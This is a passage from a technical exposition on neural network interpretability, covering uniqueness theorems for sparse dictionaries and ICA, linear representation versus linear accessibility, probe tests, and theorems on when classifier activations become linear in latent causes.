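Much smaller bounds exist when m is no larger than d, a condition that excludes superposition. Cohen and Gillis prove that the number of well-spread samples needs to grow only in proportion to m³/(m − k)², which is proportional to m if a fixed share of each code is zero. Gribonval and Schnass prove that, under a random model of the codes, about m log m samples are enough to make a sufficiently incoherent dictionary a local minimum of the L1 penalty.

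Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem can apply when a rival dictionary has more columns than A, but it then guarantees recovery of fewer of A's columns. With the four supports above and a rival with five columns, it guarantees recovery of at least three of the four true directions, provided each support has at least 11 codes. It can also guarantee recovery of a dictionary that violates the spark condition if the confusable combinations of features do not occur in the data.

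### Rivals with a different size or sparsity

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder don't know the true number of features or how many are active at once. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues also start from h(x) = A z(x), with m features and at most k active, and prove a theorem that compares A with dictionaries that differ in both numbers. They require unit-length columns and nonnegative feature values, so only the order of the features remains undetermined.

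They replace the spark condition with a quantitative version, which requires the length of A v to be at least γ times the length of v for every 2k-sparse vector v, where γ is a fixed positive constant. Richness requires that, for each set of k features, the codes on those features not fit into any finite number of smaller subspaces. Two features whose values vary freely meet this requirement, but two whose values are always in the ratio 2 to 1 do not, because all their joint codes lie on one line.

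Theorem 1 concerns a rival with m′ columns and at most k′ active features that reproduces h(x) exactly for every input. The rival must meet the same kind of length condition for its own sparsity k′. It must then equal A, up to the order of the features, if any of these holds:

- m′ = m and k′ = k
- k′ < k
- m′ < m and k′ < 2k

A rival dictionary with k′ < k cannot equal A, because richness ensures that A uses k features on some input. So every exact dictionary must use at least k active features on some input, and one with fewer columns than A must use at least 2k. For example, if A has 1,000 columns and uses at most 10 at a time, an exact dictionary with 999 columns must use at least 20 on some input.

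The factor of two cannot be improved in general. Suppose the columns are again (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), but only one is active at a time. A rival dictionary with just the first two columns can represent the same data, because the third column is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. This dictionary has one column fewer but sometimes uses two features instead of one.

The proof begins, like Hillar and Sommer's, by showing that any k columns of A lie in the span of some k′ columns of the rival. Each direction a_i then has a unique k′-sparse description in terms of the rival's columns, and the proof links a_i to every rival column in that description. Any k of the true directions are linked to at most k′ rival columns in total. Any set of up to 2k directions is independent, so it is linked to at least as many rival columns as it contains. If k′ is less than 2k, a result about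 matchings in graphs shows that each a_i can be paired with a rival column of its own, so the rival has at least m columns. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final version of the theorem and checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

The theorem does not cover larger dictionaries with the same or greater k. It could not cover them all, because adding a column that no code uses gives a different dictionary with the same fit. The richness condition is also an idealisation. When k is at least 2, any finite collection of codes lies on finitely many lines, and a language model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context has only finitely many inputs. For any one rival dictionary, however, a large enough finite set of well-spread codes would suffice in place of this condition.

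Peng and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't prove that such features exist. They suggest that one might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, given how much the features of trained autoencoders vary. Their experiments test predictions from another theorem, about dictionaries that are too small and fit only approximately.

### Uniqueness from statistical independence

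Linear independent component analysis also starts from h = A z, but it assumes that the features are independent instead of sparse, so knowing the value of one feature gives no information about the others. The standard uniqueness result, which Comon proved in 1994, is that the dictionary is unique up to order and scale if there are as many features as activations, A is invertible, and at most one feature is Gaussian.

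The rotation example shows why Gaussian features are a problem. Rotating features with other distributions generally makes them dependent. Suppose each of two features is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and A has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). The activation vectors are the four corners of a square. Rotating the codes by 45 degrees makes exactly one of the two feature values zero on every input and the other √2 or −√2. The new values are uncorrelated but not independent, since one is zero exactly when the other is not.

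The general proof relies on a theorem of Darmois and Skitovich. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) states it as follows: if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. The features of a rival dictionary are weighted sums of the true features, so if they are also independent, any true feature that appears in more than one of them must be Gaussian. A single Gaussian feature is not enough to create an ambiguity.

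Non-Gaussian distributions are one way to obtain uniqueness. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) mentions two others, which use correlations over time or distributions that change over time.

The square also shows that assuming independence and assuming sparsity can lead to different dictionaries for the same data. Only the original columns give independent feature values, by Comon's theorem, while only the rotated columns give a single active feature on each input. Each dictionary is unique among those that satisfy its assumption, so uniqueness alone doesn't show that the assumption fits the network.

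Independence is a strong assumption for language models. For example, a text that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is more likely to mention San Francisco. The sparse theorems allow such correlations as long as the combinations of features they require still occur. If one feature is active only when another is, some combinations never occur, and the strict richness condition fails.

When independent features are in superposition, they outnumber the activations, so A has no inverse and a linear readout cannot recover all the feature values exactly, even if the dictionary is known. Two or more Gaussian features still rule out uniqueness, and *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* shows that even a single Gaussian feature needs separate treatment.

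Even a unique dictionary can take too much data to find in practice. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (2026) considers ten independent, non-Gaussian features mixed into two activations, in directions spaced 18 degrees apart. Everything is known except the angle by which the whole arrangement is rotated. The data determine this angle in principle, up to multiples of 18 degrees. But any method needs at least about 60 million observations to estimate it to within 4.5 degrees with a probability of at least 75%, whatever the true angle.

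### Where the network map enters

Of Hillar and Sommer's four premises, exact linear mixing restricts the map from feature values to activations, sparsity restricts the codes, the spark condition restricts A, and richness restricts which codes occur in the data. None of them restricts how activations depend on the input x, which serves only as a label for a code.

The other theorems have the same structure. Squires and Ravikumar introduce a network that maps inputs to activations, but their uniqueness theorems involve only a distribution of feature values and a mixing map. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a particular training method for sparse autoencoders can recover the true features. Its model of the data also starts with activations that are sparse sums of feature directions. In Peng and colleagues' theorem, the inputs form an arbitrary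 set.

A small nonlinear network can therefore satisfy all the premises. Let the input be any pair of real numbers and let the features be

z_1(x) = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and z_2(x) = ReLU(x_2 − x_1).

These are the two halves of the second exclusive-or circuit above. Here the layer represents them along two non-parallel directions, a_1 and a_2, so its activations are h(x) = z_1(x) a_1 + z_2(x) a_2. The network map is not additive, because h(1, 0) is a_1 and h(0, 1) is a_2, but h(1, 1) is 0. The mixing is still linear, at most one feature is active on any input, and the inputs (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2) provide enough codes for k = 1. Any two-column dictionary that reproduces the activations with one feature at a time must therefore have columns parallel to a_1 and a_2.

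Without the ReLUs, the premises would fail. The feature values would be x_1 − x_2 and x_2 − x_1, which are both nonzero unless x_1 equals x_2. All activations would lie on a line along a_1 − a_2, so nobody could recover the two directions from them.

This is an instance of a more general point. If inputs fill a continuous region, a feature that is a nonzero linear function of the input has the value zero only on a thin slice of that region. Almost every input then activates every such feature, so the codes are not sparse. For inputs of this kind, the theorems need features that depend nonlinearly on the input. (Text is different, because its inputs are discrete, and a linear function of a word's identity can be zero for most words.)

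The network map still affects whether the theorems apply, because the map and the choice of data together determine which codes occur. A network might compute features that are rarely zero, which violates sparsity, or features that never appear in some combinations, which can violate richness. Researchers can also miss some combinations by sampling only one kind of text.

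## Combining features linearly and reading them out linearly

In h(x) = A z(x), feature values combine linearly into activations. Researchers also call a feature linear when a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, returns its value. *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on the linear representation hypothesis, distinguishes at least three things that people have studied under that name.

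Garg and colleagues point out that researchers often treat linear representation and linear accessibility as equivalent. Linear representation is the equation itself, while linear accessibility requires a linear readout to recover every feature value with an error below some ε.

Linear representation implies linear accessibility when the columns of A are linearly independent, which requires the layer to have no more features than dimensions. Even then, a feature's probe may not point in the feature's own direction. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) returns the value of "cat" exactly, because its inner product is 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction. The probe for "happy" is (0, 1.25). Each probe has to be perpendicular to the other feature's direction, and since the two directions are not perpendicular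 to each other, neither probe is parallel to its own feature's direction.

Garg and colleagues construct high-dimensional dictionaries in which each feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its direction, while the directions of different features are almost parallel. This requires long vectors. If all probes and directions have length close to 1, each probe must roughly match its direction. The uniqueness theorems are about the directions, which are the columns of A, so a probe can read a feature accurately without approximating its column.

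### Three directions in a plane

With more features than dimensions, linear representation no longer implies exact linear accessibility. In the earlier example of three directions spaced 120 degrees apart, let a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (−1/2, √3/2) and a_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2). Suppose feature values are non-negative and at most one feature is active. If feature 1 has the value t, the activations are (t, 0), and their inner products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The first reading is correct, but the other two contain interference from feature 1. Setting negative values to zero recovers the exact code, (t, 0, 0).

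No other linear readout avoids the problem. The three directions sum to zero, so any probe's inner products with them also sum to zero. A probe that gives 1 on its own feature must then give a total of −1 on the other two. Adding a constant offset helps only if active features always have the same strength. For example, the probe (2/3)a_1 with an offset of 1/3 gives the right value whenever exactly one feature is active with value 1, but it gives 1/3 when no feature is active.

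In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues use the same three vectors to store amounts of red, green and blue in two dimensions. Any mix of at most two of these colours has a unique position in the plane. Each pair of vectors spans its own 120-degree sector, so the position of h shows which pair is active, and two equations then give the two values.

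The ReLU readout fails on some of these mixtures. For the code (3, 1, 0), the inner products are 2.5, −0.5 and −2, so the ReLU returns (2.5, 0, 0) and misses the green. Recovering the code requires a readout that determines the active features together rather than one by one. If all three colours can be active, no readout can always recover the code, because a dark red with the code (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with the code (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same activations.

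### How many dimensions a readout needs

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d a layer needs for a readout to work on every k-sparse code. For nonlinear readouts, they use a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few linear measurements. A constant multiple of k log(m/k) dimensions is enough. The readout minimises the sum of absolute values over all codes that reproduce h. With a suitable dictionary, this L1 minimisation returns every k-sparse code exactly.

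For linear readouts with feature values between −1 and 1, they prove that d must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that k² log m is enough, again up to constants that depend on ε. The table gives these dimensions for a million features, using natural logarithms and ignoring the constants. It also lists the 2k dimensions that the spark condition requires.

| Active at once k | Spark condition | L1 minimisation | Linear readout |
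|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 115 | 500 |
| 32 | 64 | 330 | 3,060 |
| 100 | 200 | 920 | 20,000 |

With k = 32, a linear readout needs roughly nine times as many dimensions as L1 minimisation. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give the number of dimensions each method needs for recovery at k = 100 and note that a typical language model layer, with 4,096 dimensions, falls between the two. This comparison is only suggestive because the figures leave out constants.

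The factor k² arises because interference from active features adds up. Suppose each feature's probe is its own direction, all directions have length 1, and the inner product of any two is smaller than ε/k. Since at most k features are active, their total interference with a reading stays below ε. Random directions have inner products this small once d is on the order of k² log m/ε².

To show that no other choice of probes does much better, Garg and colleagues consider the m-by-m matrix of inner products between probes and directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank is at most d.

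1. If d is too small, a theorem of Alon on such matrices implies that every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one disturbs the other's probe by more than ε/k.
2. Counting these pairs shows that some probe has at least 2k features that each disturb it by more than ε/k.
3. At least k of those features push the reading in the same direction. When these k are all active at full strength, the error exceeds ε.

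Adding an offset and a ReLU to each probe does not reduce the order of this bound, at least for features that are either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's output is positive exactly when a feature is active, the linear reading must already exceed a fixed threshold exactly when the feature is active. In the 120-degree example with one active feature, the sign of the linear reading already shows whether a feature is active, and the ReLU only corrects the values. The encoder of a ReLU sparse autoencoder consists of probes with an offset and a ReLU, so the bound applies to it too.

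The bound covers every combination of k features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that a linear readout needs only on the order of k log m dimensions if it may fail with a small probability. The result assumes random feature directions and a set of active features fixed in advance.

The difference is large even with the constants included. For a million features with 32 active, an allowed error of 1/2, no noise and a failure probability of 1%, Vompa's formula gives about 4,900 dimensions. Garg and colleagues' formula, whose guarantee holds for every code at once, gives about 264,000. Both numbers are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for a linear readout followed by a ReLU, which can identify up to about d/log m active features when they are chosen at random but only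 about √d in the worst case.

Which guarantee matters depends on which features occur together. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions without much harm as long as they appear together, but they must be separable when a text is about Christmas in July.

### Why uniqueness needs only some readout

The spark condition guarantees that some function recovers each activation vector's k-sparse code, but the uniqueness theorems don't require this function to be linear or efficient to compute.

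For k = 1, the 120-degree dictionary satisfies the spark condition because no two of its columns are parallel. Three nonzero codes per feature are enough to satisfy the richness condition. Any other three-column dictionary that reproduces those nine activation vectors with one active feature at a time must therefore have the same three directions. The dictionary is unique even though no linear readout can return its feature values exactly. Linear accessibility matters mainly for the network's own computation, because the next layer can easily use a feature that a weighted sum returns.

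### What linear probes show about mixing

A linear probe can fail even when the mixing is exactly linear. In the earlier example of two features sharing one dimension, with h = z_1 − z_2, the best linear probe explains half the variance of each feature, however rarely the features are active. Shi and colleagues calculate that a ReLU readout explains about 99% when each feature is independently active 1% of the time. A poor probe score therefore doesn't show that a layer lacks a feature or mixes its features nonlinearly.

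Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes on synthetic activations that were exact linear mixtures of more features than there were dimensions. The probes had to predict whether one feature's value was above 0.5, and the test data contained combinations of features that were left out of the training data. With up to 500 features, linear probes were right on about 83% of the new combinations, a classical dictionary learning method on 92%, and a sparse solver given the true dictionary on about 97%. A probe can do well in training by relying on features that always accompany the target, and then fail when those features no longer accompany it.

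A successful linear probe is weak evidence for linear mixing, because it requires only that some weighted sum of the activations equal the feature. The rest of the activations can depend on the feature in any way. Suppose a factor z takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the activations are (z, 3z²). A probe that reads the first coordinate recovers z exactly. But the three activation vectors, (−1, 3), (0, 0) and (1, 3), do not lie on a line, so the activations are not z times a fixed direction, even with a constant added.

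Fitting in the opposite direction reveals the problem. The best linear prediction of these activations from z gets the first coordinate right and can only guess the average of the second. It accounts for a quarter of the total variance, so its R² is 0.25, while the probe has an R² of 1. (R² is the share of variance that a prediction explains.)

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) applies this reverse test to networks. In its simulation, two factors vary independently between −1 and 1. A fixed random map turns them into 256 cosine values, which are the input to a small ReLU network. The paper compares untrained networks with networks trained so that a linear readout returns the two factors.

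In untrained networks, the probe's R² is already close to 1 at a width of about 100. A wide random network computes many different nonlinear functions of its input, and some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth function, including each factor. High probe accuracy can thus come from having enough neurons rather than from anything the network has learned. The reverse test separates the networks clearly at a width of 1,024:

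| Network | Factors from activations, R² | Activations from factors, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Weight decay penalizes large weights. Reading a factor from a direction in which the activations vary little takes large readout weights, so Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay pushes the factors into the directions with the most variance. In the network trained with weight decay, two directions contain 99.6% of the variance, and the square of possible factor values becomes a nearly flat sheet, whereas the sheet is curved in the untrained network.

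The network trained with weight decay is strongly nonlinear, even though the map from the two factors to its activations is almost linear. On 2,000 test inputs, its ReLUs showed about 1,988 different on/off patterns, whereas a network that acted as a single linear map plus a constant would show one. Only about a quarter of the variance in its input was linear in the factors.

### Pretrained vision models

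Kutluozen and colleagues also tested six pretrained vision transformers on drawn scenes of four people and two animals, with their 12 position coordinates as the factors. For DINOv3-B/16, which was trained on images without labels, probes reached an average R² of 0.91, compared with 0.66 for an untrained copy. The reverse R² was 0.19, compared with 0.02 for the untrained copy. For all six models, the reverse R² was 0.15 to 0.24 higher than for their untrained copies.

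These scores have a ceiling below 1. Linear predictions from 12 factors can vary in at most 12 directions, so they cannot explain more variance than the layer's 12 most variable directions contain. DINOv3-B/16 reached about 31% of this ceiling, and its untrained copy about 4%. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, the two pretrained models tested reached 28–36%. Across all datasets, the highest share for a pretrained transformer was 53%.

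From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, the probe R² on the drawn scenes rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining adds structure aligned with the factors to a rich set of other features. This is plausible, since a general-purpose model would be expected to represent more than the positions of six figures.

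A low reverse score is not evidence against h(x) = A z(x), because the test covers only a chosen list of factors, whereas the dictionary model includes every feature in the layer. If a layer mixes thousands of features linearly, any 12 of them may explain little of its variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the test underweights sparse features and features in superposition, which sparse autoencoders are meant to find.

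A high reverse score can also be misleading. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes on a plain background, the untrained copy of DINOv3-B/16 had a reverse R² of 0.61, compared with 0.09 for the pretrained model, even though probes worked better on the pretrained model. The untrained model's activations varied mostly along one or two directions, and much of that variation was linear in the factors. On images this simple, a network can score well without learning anything if its activations stay close to its input.

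A factor also scores low if a layer encodes it faithfully but along a curve. For instance, if a layer stores an angle as a point on a circle, the point determines the angle exactly, but a linear prediction of the point from the angle explains only about 30% of the variance.

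## When linear mixing is a real claim, and the grounds for it

Without restrictions on the features, the equation h(x) = A z(x) holds for every network. If A is the identity matrix and each neuron counts as a feature, then z_i(x) is the i-th activation, and the equation is exact for a trained network, an untrained one or a list of random numbers.

Another dictionary that always satisfies the equation has one feature per input. Feature i has the value 1 on the i-th input and 0 on all others, and its direction a_i is the activation vector for that input. Every code then has a single active feature, so requiring sparse codes is not enough to make the equation a real claim.

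### What gives the equation content

The neuron dictionary has only d columns, but its codes are sparse only if few neurons are active at a time. The dictionary with one feature per input has sparse codes, but it would need a column for each of the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used, and it has no column for a new input. It also violates the richness condition, because each feature occurs with only one value.

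Requiring both sparse codes and a limited dictionary makes the claim of linear mixing refutable. Suppose a layer has three units, and each activation vector is claimed to be a linear combination of at most two of three features. Each pair of dictionary columns spans a plane through the origin, so all activation vectors must lie on three such planes. Six random vectors can always meet this requirement, since each plane can be chosen to contain two of them. Seven almost never can, because one plane would have to contain three. It would therefore be a substantial fact about the layer if thousands of its activation vectors fit.

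The same reasoning applies to larger layers. If k is less than d, the k-sparse combinations of m columns have zero volume in d-dimensional space. Real activations fit only approximately, so in practice the claim is about how small the error is for a given m and k.

The other way to make the equation a testable claim is to name the features before looking at the activations. The claim can then fail, as it did for the two bits in the exclusive-or layer. If researchers can add features afterwards, they can often rewrite a nonlinear mixing as a linear one. Adding the product of the bits as a feature did this in that layer.

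Lee and colleagues describe a similar way of avoiding refutation in the literature. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that all features a network uses have linear directions, so one counterexample refutes it. The weak form is that only some features do, so its defenders can respond to any counterexample by saying that the feature was not one of them. Lee and colleagues find that most papers rely on the weak form.

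### Adding an elephant and a ball

Klindt and colleagues run a test with features named in advance, comparing pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together.

The researchers measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Their baseline was the similarity of the activations for the separate pictures. Over the 10 further examples, the sum had a significant advantage over this baseline in the activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the pixels (p ≈ 0.88).

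They also tried an analogy, adding the activations for "elephant" and "pink ball" and subtracting those for "ball". The result had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the activations for "pink elephant". "Pink" therefore seems to contribute roughly the same vector to a ball and to an elephant, at least in this example.

If additivity held for all combinations of causes, the map from causes to activations would have to be linear. Adding a cause to itself shows that doubling it doubles its contribution. The same argument works for every fraction, and continuity extends the result to irrational numbers.

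The test is weaker than its p-value suggests. Cosine similarity ignores length, and the average of two vectors points in the same direction as their sum, so the test cannot distinguish a layer that adds from one that averages. A sum can also beat the baseline without additivity. Suppose three activation vectors share a part of length 1, each also has its own part of length 1, and all these parts are perpendicular. Any two of the vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but the sum of two has a similarity of 0.58 to the third. This effect could occur in pixels too, where the test found nothing, so it is probably not the whole explanation. Comparing each sum with the activations for an unrelated pair of objects would be a more direct control.

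Klindt and colleagues also describe the binding problem, a case in which simple additivity must fail. "A blue triangle and a red square" and "a blue square and a red triangle" contain the same four concepts. If the activations were just the sum of one fixed vector for each concept, the two scenes would have identical activations. A layer that distinguishes the scenes must either mix these concepts nonlinearly or have further features, such as "blue triangle".

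### Why training could make the mixing linear

An input's latents are the causes behind it, and g is the nonlinear map from latents to inputs. The combined map from latents to activations is linear only if the network undoes the nonlinearity of g. Knowing whether it does would be valuable, because without linear mixing one cannot, in general, recover the latents from activations alone.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) gives an early proof for ordinary classifiers. It assumes that the latents of each input form a point on a sphere. The latents of each class scatter around that class's own centre on the sphere in a bell-shaped distribution, with the same spread for every class. The map g from latents to inputs may be any continuous function that never sends two points to the same input. A network learns to predict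 the class, using a linear classifier on its last layer of activations. The paper proves that if training reaches the lowest possible loss, the map from latents to activations is linear.

The labels can be almost arbitrary. A companion theorem covers a method that treats each training image as its own class and gives variants of the image, such as crops, the same label.

The simulations used a random invertible network as g and 1,000 samples from 100 classes. They measured how well a linear function of the activations predicted the true latents.

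| Latents | Scatter around the class centres | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | As assumed | 99.8% |
| 10 | As assumed | 97.2% |
| 20 | As assumed | 82.1% |
| 5 | As assumed, but much tighter | 65.5% |
| 5 | Normal distribution (violates the assumption) | 99.6% |
| 5 | Laplace distribution (violates the assumption) | 85.4% |

Probe scores like these are usually weak evidence about mixing. Here, however, there are as many activations as latents, so a linear function that recovers all the latents exactly from the activations can be inverted to give the activations as a linear function of the latents. The scores fall well below 100% in two settings that satisfy the assumption about scatter, so finite training can fail to produce the predicted result even in a small problem.

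The tests on images lack this advantage because the networks had many more activations than known factors. In one test, networks learned only to classify objects in simple rendered scenes. On the Shapes 3D dataset, a linear readout of a convolutional network predicted the object's size with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a readout of the pixels. Reizinger and colleagues left out factors such as orientation, which return to their starting value after a full turn and may follow a curve in the activations.

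They also tested two classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, using yes-or-no properties annotated by people. Linear readouts of the second-to-last layer mostly predicted these properties significantly better than chance. Some properties, such as whether a picture was darker than usual, could also be read from the raw pixels or an untrained network. The researchers acknowledge that the annotated properties are probably not the true latents. Lee and colleagues object more generally that such tests depend on assumptions about the latents that are hard to justify outside the dataset.

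### The log-ratio argument

Junze Zhou and David Klindt, a co-author of the two works just described, prove a more general result in *Complete or Sparse*. The latents z_1, …, z_m no longer have to lie on a sphere, and the map g from latents to inputs is continuous and invertible. Because g is invertible, the latents are a function of the input and can serve as the feature values z(x).

The main assumption is that the probability of an input x having label y is proportional to exp(w_y · z(x)), where w_y is the weight vector for class y and z(x) is the vector of latents. The labels are then log-linear in the latents, meaning the log of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is a linear function of the latents. The model of Reizinger and colleagues implies this when all classes are equally common.

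The network's output has the same form. A linear classifier with a weight vector u_y for each class predicts label y with probability proportional to exp(u_y · h(x)). Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability that the classifier gives to the actual label. Linearity follows in four steps.

1. The cross-entropy equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The KL divergence is zero only if they agree.
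2. If the layer is wide enough, some network achieves zero divergence, so every network at the global optimum predicts the true probabilities.
3. For any two classes y and y′, the true and predicted ratios of their probabilities must therefore be equal. Taking logarithms gives (u_y − u_y′) · h(x) = (w_y − w_y′) · z(x).
4. Each pair of classes provides one such equation, linear in both the activations and the latents. Solving them together gives the activations as a linear function of the latents, apart from any part of the activations that the classifier ignores.

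With two latents, two activations and three classes, suppose the log-ratio of class 1 to class 3 is z_1 and that of class 2 to class 3 is z_2. If the classifier has u_1 − u_3 = (2, 0) and u_2 − u_3 = (1, 1), then 2h_1 = z_1 and h_1 + h_2 = z_2. The activations must be h = (z_1/2, z_2 − z_1/2), which is linear in the latents.

The map g does not appear in these equations, so it can be nonlinear. If the input is x = (z_1, z_2 + z_1³), the network has to compute h(x) = (x_1/2, x_2 − x_1³ − x_1/2). The cubic term in h cancels the one in g.

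For the general statement, let r be the number of independent directions in the space of latents along which the log-ratios change. Theorem 4.1 states that if the layer has at least r activations, every global optimum has the form

h(x) = A z(x) + ν(x),

where A has rank r and the classifier gives no weight to ν(x). The remainder ν(x) can depend on the latents in any way, however nonlinear.

This remainder can be large. One of the ImageNet classifiers above, a ResNet-50, has 2,048 activations before its final layer and distinguishes 1,000 classes. The final layer's output depends on at most 1,000 directions in those activations, so the theorem leaves at least 1,048 dimensions unconstrained. A sparse autoencoder trained on the whole vector would have to reconstruct those dimensions too, and the theorem gives no reason to expect them to be linear in the latents.

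Zhou and Klindt tested the prediction with five latents, five activations and 100 classes, again using a fixed nonlinear network as g. In all configurations, a linear function of the activations predicted the latents almost perfectly.

### Layers that are too narrow

The result changes when the layer has fewer than r activations. No network can then match the true probabilities, and Theorem 4.2 shows that the best one is nonlinear in the latents outside special cases, such as two classes with identical weights. The proof assumes a linear optimum, h = A z, and derives a contradiction.

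1. The layer is too narrow for the latents, so A sends some nonzero latent vectors to zero. For all of them the classifier gives every class the same probability, although the true probabilities differ.
2. A flexible network can change its activations for one small region of latents and leave the rest alone. At an optimum, no such change can lower the loss. On the latents that A sends to zero, this requires the average of the class vectors u_y, weighted by the true probabilities, to stay constant.
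3. Along a line of such latents, each class contributes an exponential with its own rate to this condition. Exponentials with different rates cannot cancel each other, so the condition holds only if all the u_y are equal.
4. A classifier with equal u_y always predicts the same probability for every class. Another linear network does better than that, so the supposed optimum was not one.

*Complete or Sparse* simulated this result with r = 8 (the paper writes n′ for r), eight latents and 64 classes. It compared a linear map from latents to activations and a nonlinear network with three hidden layers, using 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 activations. Below eight activations, the nonlinear network reached a lower KL divergence for all three latent distributions tested. From eight upwards, both came close to zero. Both maps received the latents directly, so the simulation shows when a nonlinear map does better,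 but doesn't test whether a network learns to undo g.

A language model may well be in the narrow regime. It predicts the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, usually using a layer with only a few thousand activations. If the log-ratios between tokens change along more directions than the layer has activations, Theorem 4.1 does not apply.

However, Theorem 4.2 leaves open whether the best narrow layer is linear in exactly sparse features, because it assumes that the latents fill some region of the m-dimensional space. Latents with at most k nonzero values, for k less than m, lie on lower-dimensional subspaces and fill no such region. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the activations are nonlinear in the given latents, but they might still be linear in other features of the input.

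### More latents than activations

Theorem 4.1 compares the number of activations with r rather than with the number of latents m, so a layer can be linear in the latents even when it has fewer activations than latents. This goes beyond the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, in which the numbers of activations and latents are equal. Klindt and colleagues had named that equality as a limitation because it rules out superposition.

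For r to be smaller than m, the labels must depend on the latents only through r weighted sums of them, A* z, where A* is a fixed r-by-m matrix. Theorem 4.4 also assumes that the latents are k-sparse and that A* satisfies the spark condition. At the global optimum, the learned matrix A then sends exactly the same vectors to zero as A*, so A satisfies the spark condition too. The part of the activations that the classifier uses therefore determines all m latents, and a sparse solver can find them given A.

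The extra step has a short proof. If A sends a latent vector to zero, that vector has no effect on the predicted log-ratios. The predicted log-ratios equal the true ones, so the vector has no effect on the labels either, and A* must also send it to zero. Since A and A* have the same rank, A also sends to zero every vector that A* does.

The theorem assumes superposition in the task rather than deriving it from a shortage of neurons. Suppose the columns of A* are the three directions spaced 120 degrees apart, so r is 2. An input with all three latents at equal strength then has the same label probabilities as an input with none, so a network trained on those labels does not distinguish the two inputs either. In the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, the network had to reproduce every feature separately and superposed them because it had too few dimensions.

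The accompanying experiment had 16 latents, r = 8 and eight activations. The map from latents to activations was linear by construction, so the experiment tested whether the latents could be recovered, not whether linearity would emerge. As the KL divergence approached zero, the set of vectors that A sends to zero converged to that of A*. A sparse solver then recovered the latents almost perfectly when one, two or three were active at once, while the best linear readout explained only about half of their variance.

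Dictionary learning, which also has to find A, did less well. Its latents had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones when only one was active at a time, and the match declined as more became active. Theorem 4.4 does not guarantee success here, because it shows only that A determines the codes. The activations determine A only if the codes also satisfy a richness condition like the ones in the uniqueness theorems.

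### When single neurons match single latents

Linear mixing usually makes each neuron respond to several latents. Theorem 4.3 gives conditions under which each neuron responds to exactly one. The numbers of latents, activations and directions that matter for the labels must all be equal, and the latents and activations must be non-negative. Within each class, the latents must be independent and exponentially distributed. Finally, training must produce the network with the smallest average squared activations among all those with the lowest loss and a fixed total variance within classes.

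Mixing raises the average squared activation under these conditions because non-negative values add up. Suppose two independent latents each have mean 1 and variance 1. If two neurons each copy a different latent, their average squared activations sum to 4. If the first neuron instead computes (z_1 + z_2)/√2, the total variance is unchanged, but the sum rises to 5. Negative weights could avoid this increase, but they would sometimes make the activations negative.

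This may be one reason individual neurons can be interpretable, though it applies only when features do not outnumber neurons. In the simulations, linearity was much easier to obtain than neurons with a single meaning. Within a million training steps, the average correlation between latents and their matching neurons reached 0.90 in only 3 of 10 runs without weight decay, but in all 10 runs with a weight decay of 0.03.

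Zhou and Klindt then relaxed the assumptions one at a time, starting from a set-up in which linear alignment was 0.995 and the neuron correlation was 0.994. Making the latents moderately dependent lowered both only to about 0.97. Another assumption is that the entropy of the latents, a measure of their spread, is the same in every class. Violating it strongly lowered the neuron correlation to 0.66 but left linear alignment at 0.96, and adding an offset to the classifier reversed most of the drop. The assumption that latents are non-negative mattered most. When they flipped the sign of each latent with a probability of 0.5, the neuron correlation fell to 0.05.

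The theory was also tested indirectly in real systems. If networks recover the same latents on single neurons, a neuron that scores as interpretable in one network should tend to have a close match in another. The correlation between interpretability and matching was positive for all 12 ordered pairs of four vision models, and weaker but still positive for language models. For neurons recorded in two macaques, it was 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant. The pattern in the artificial networks fits the theory, but clear and common properties of the data might produce it under other theories too.

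### How much the premises already assume

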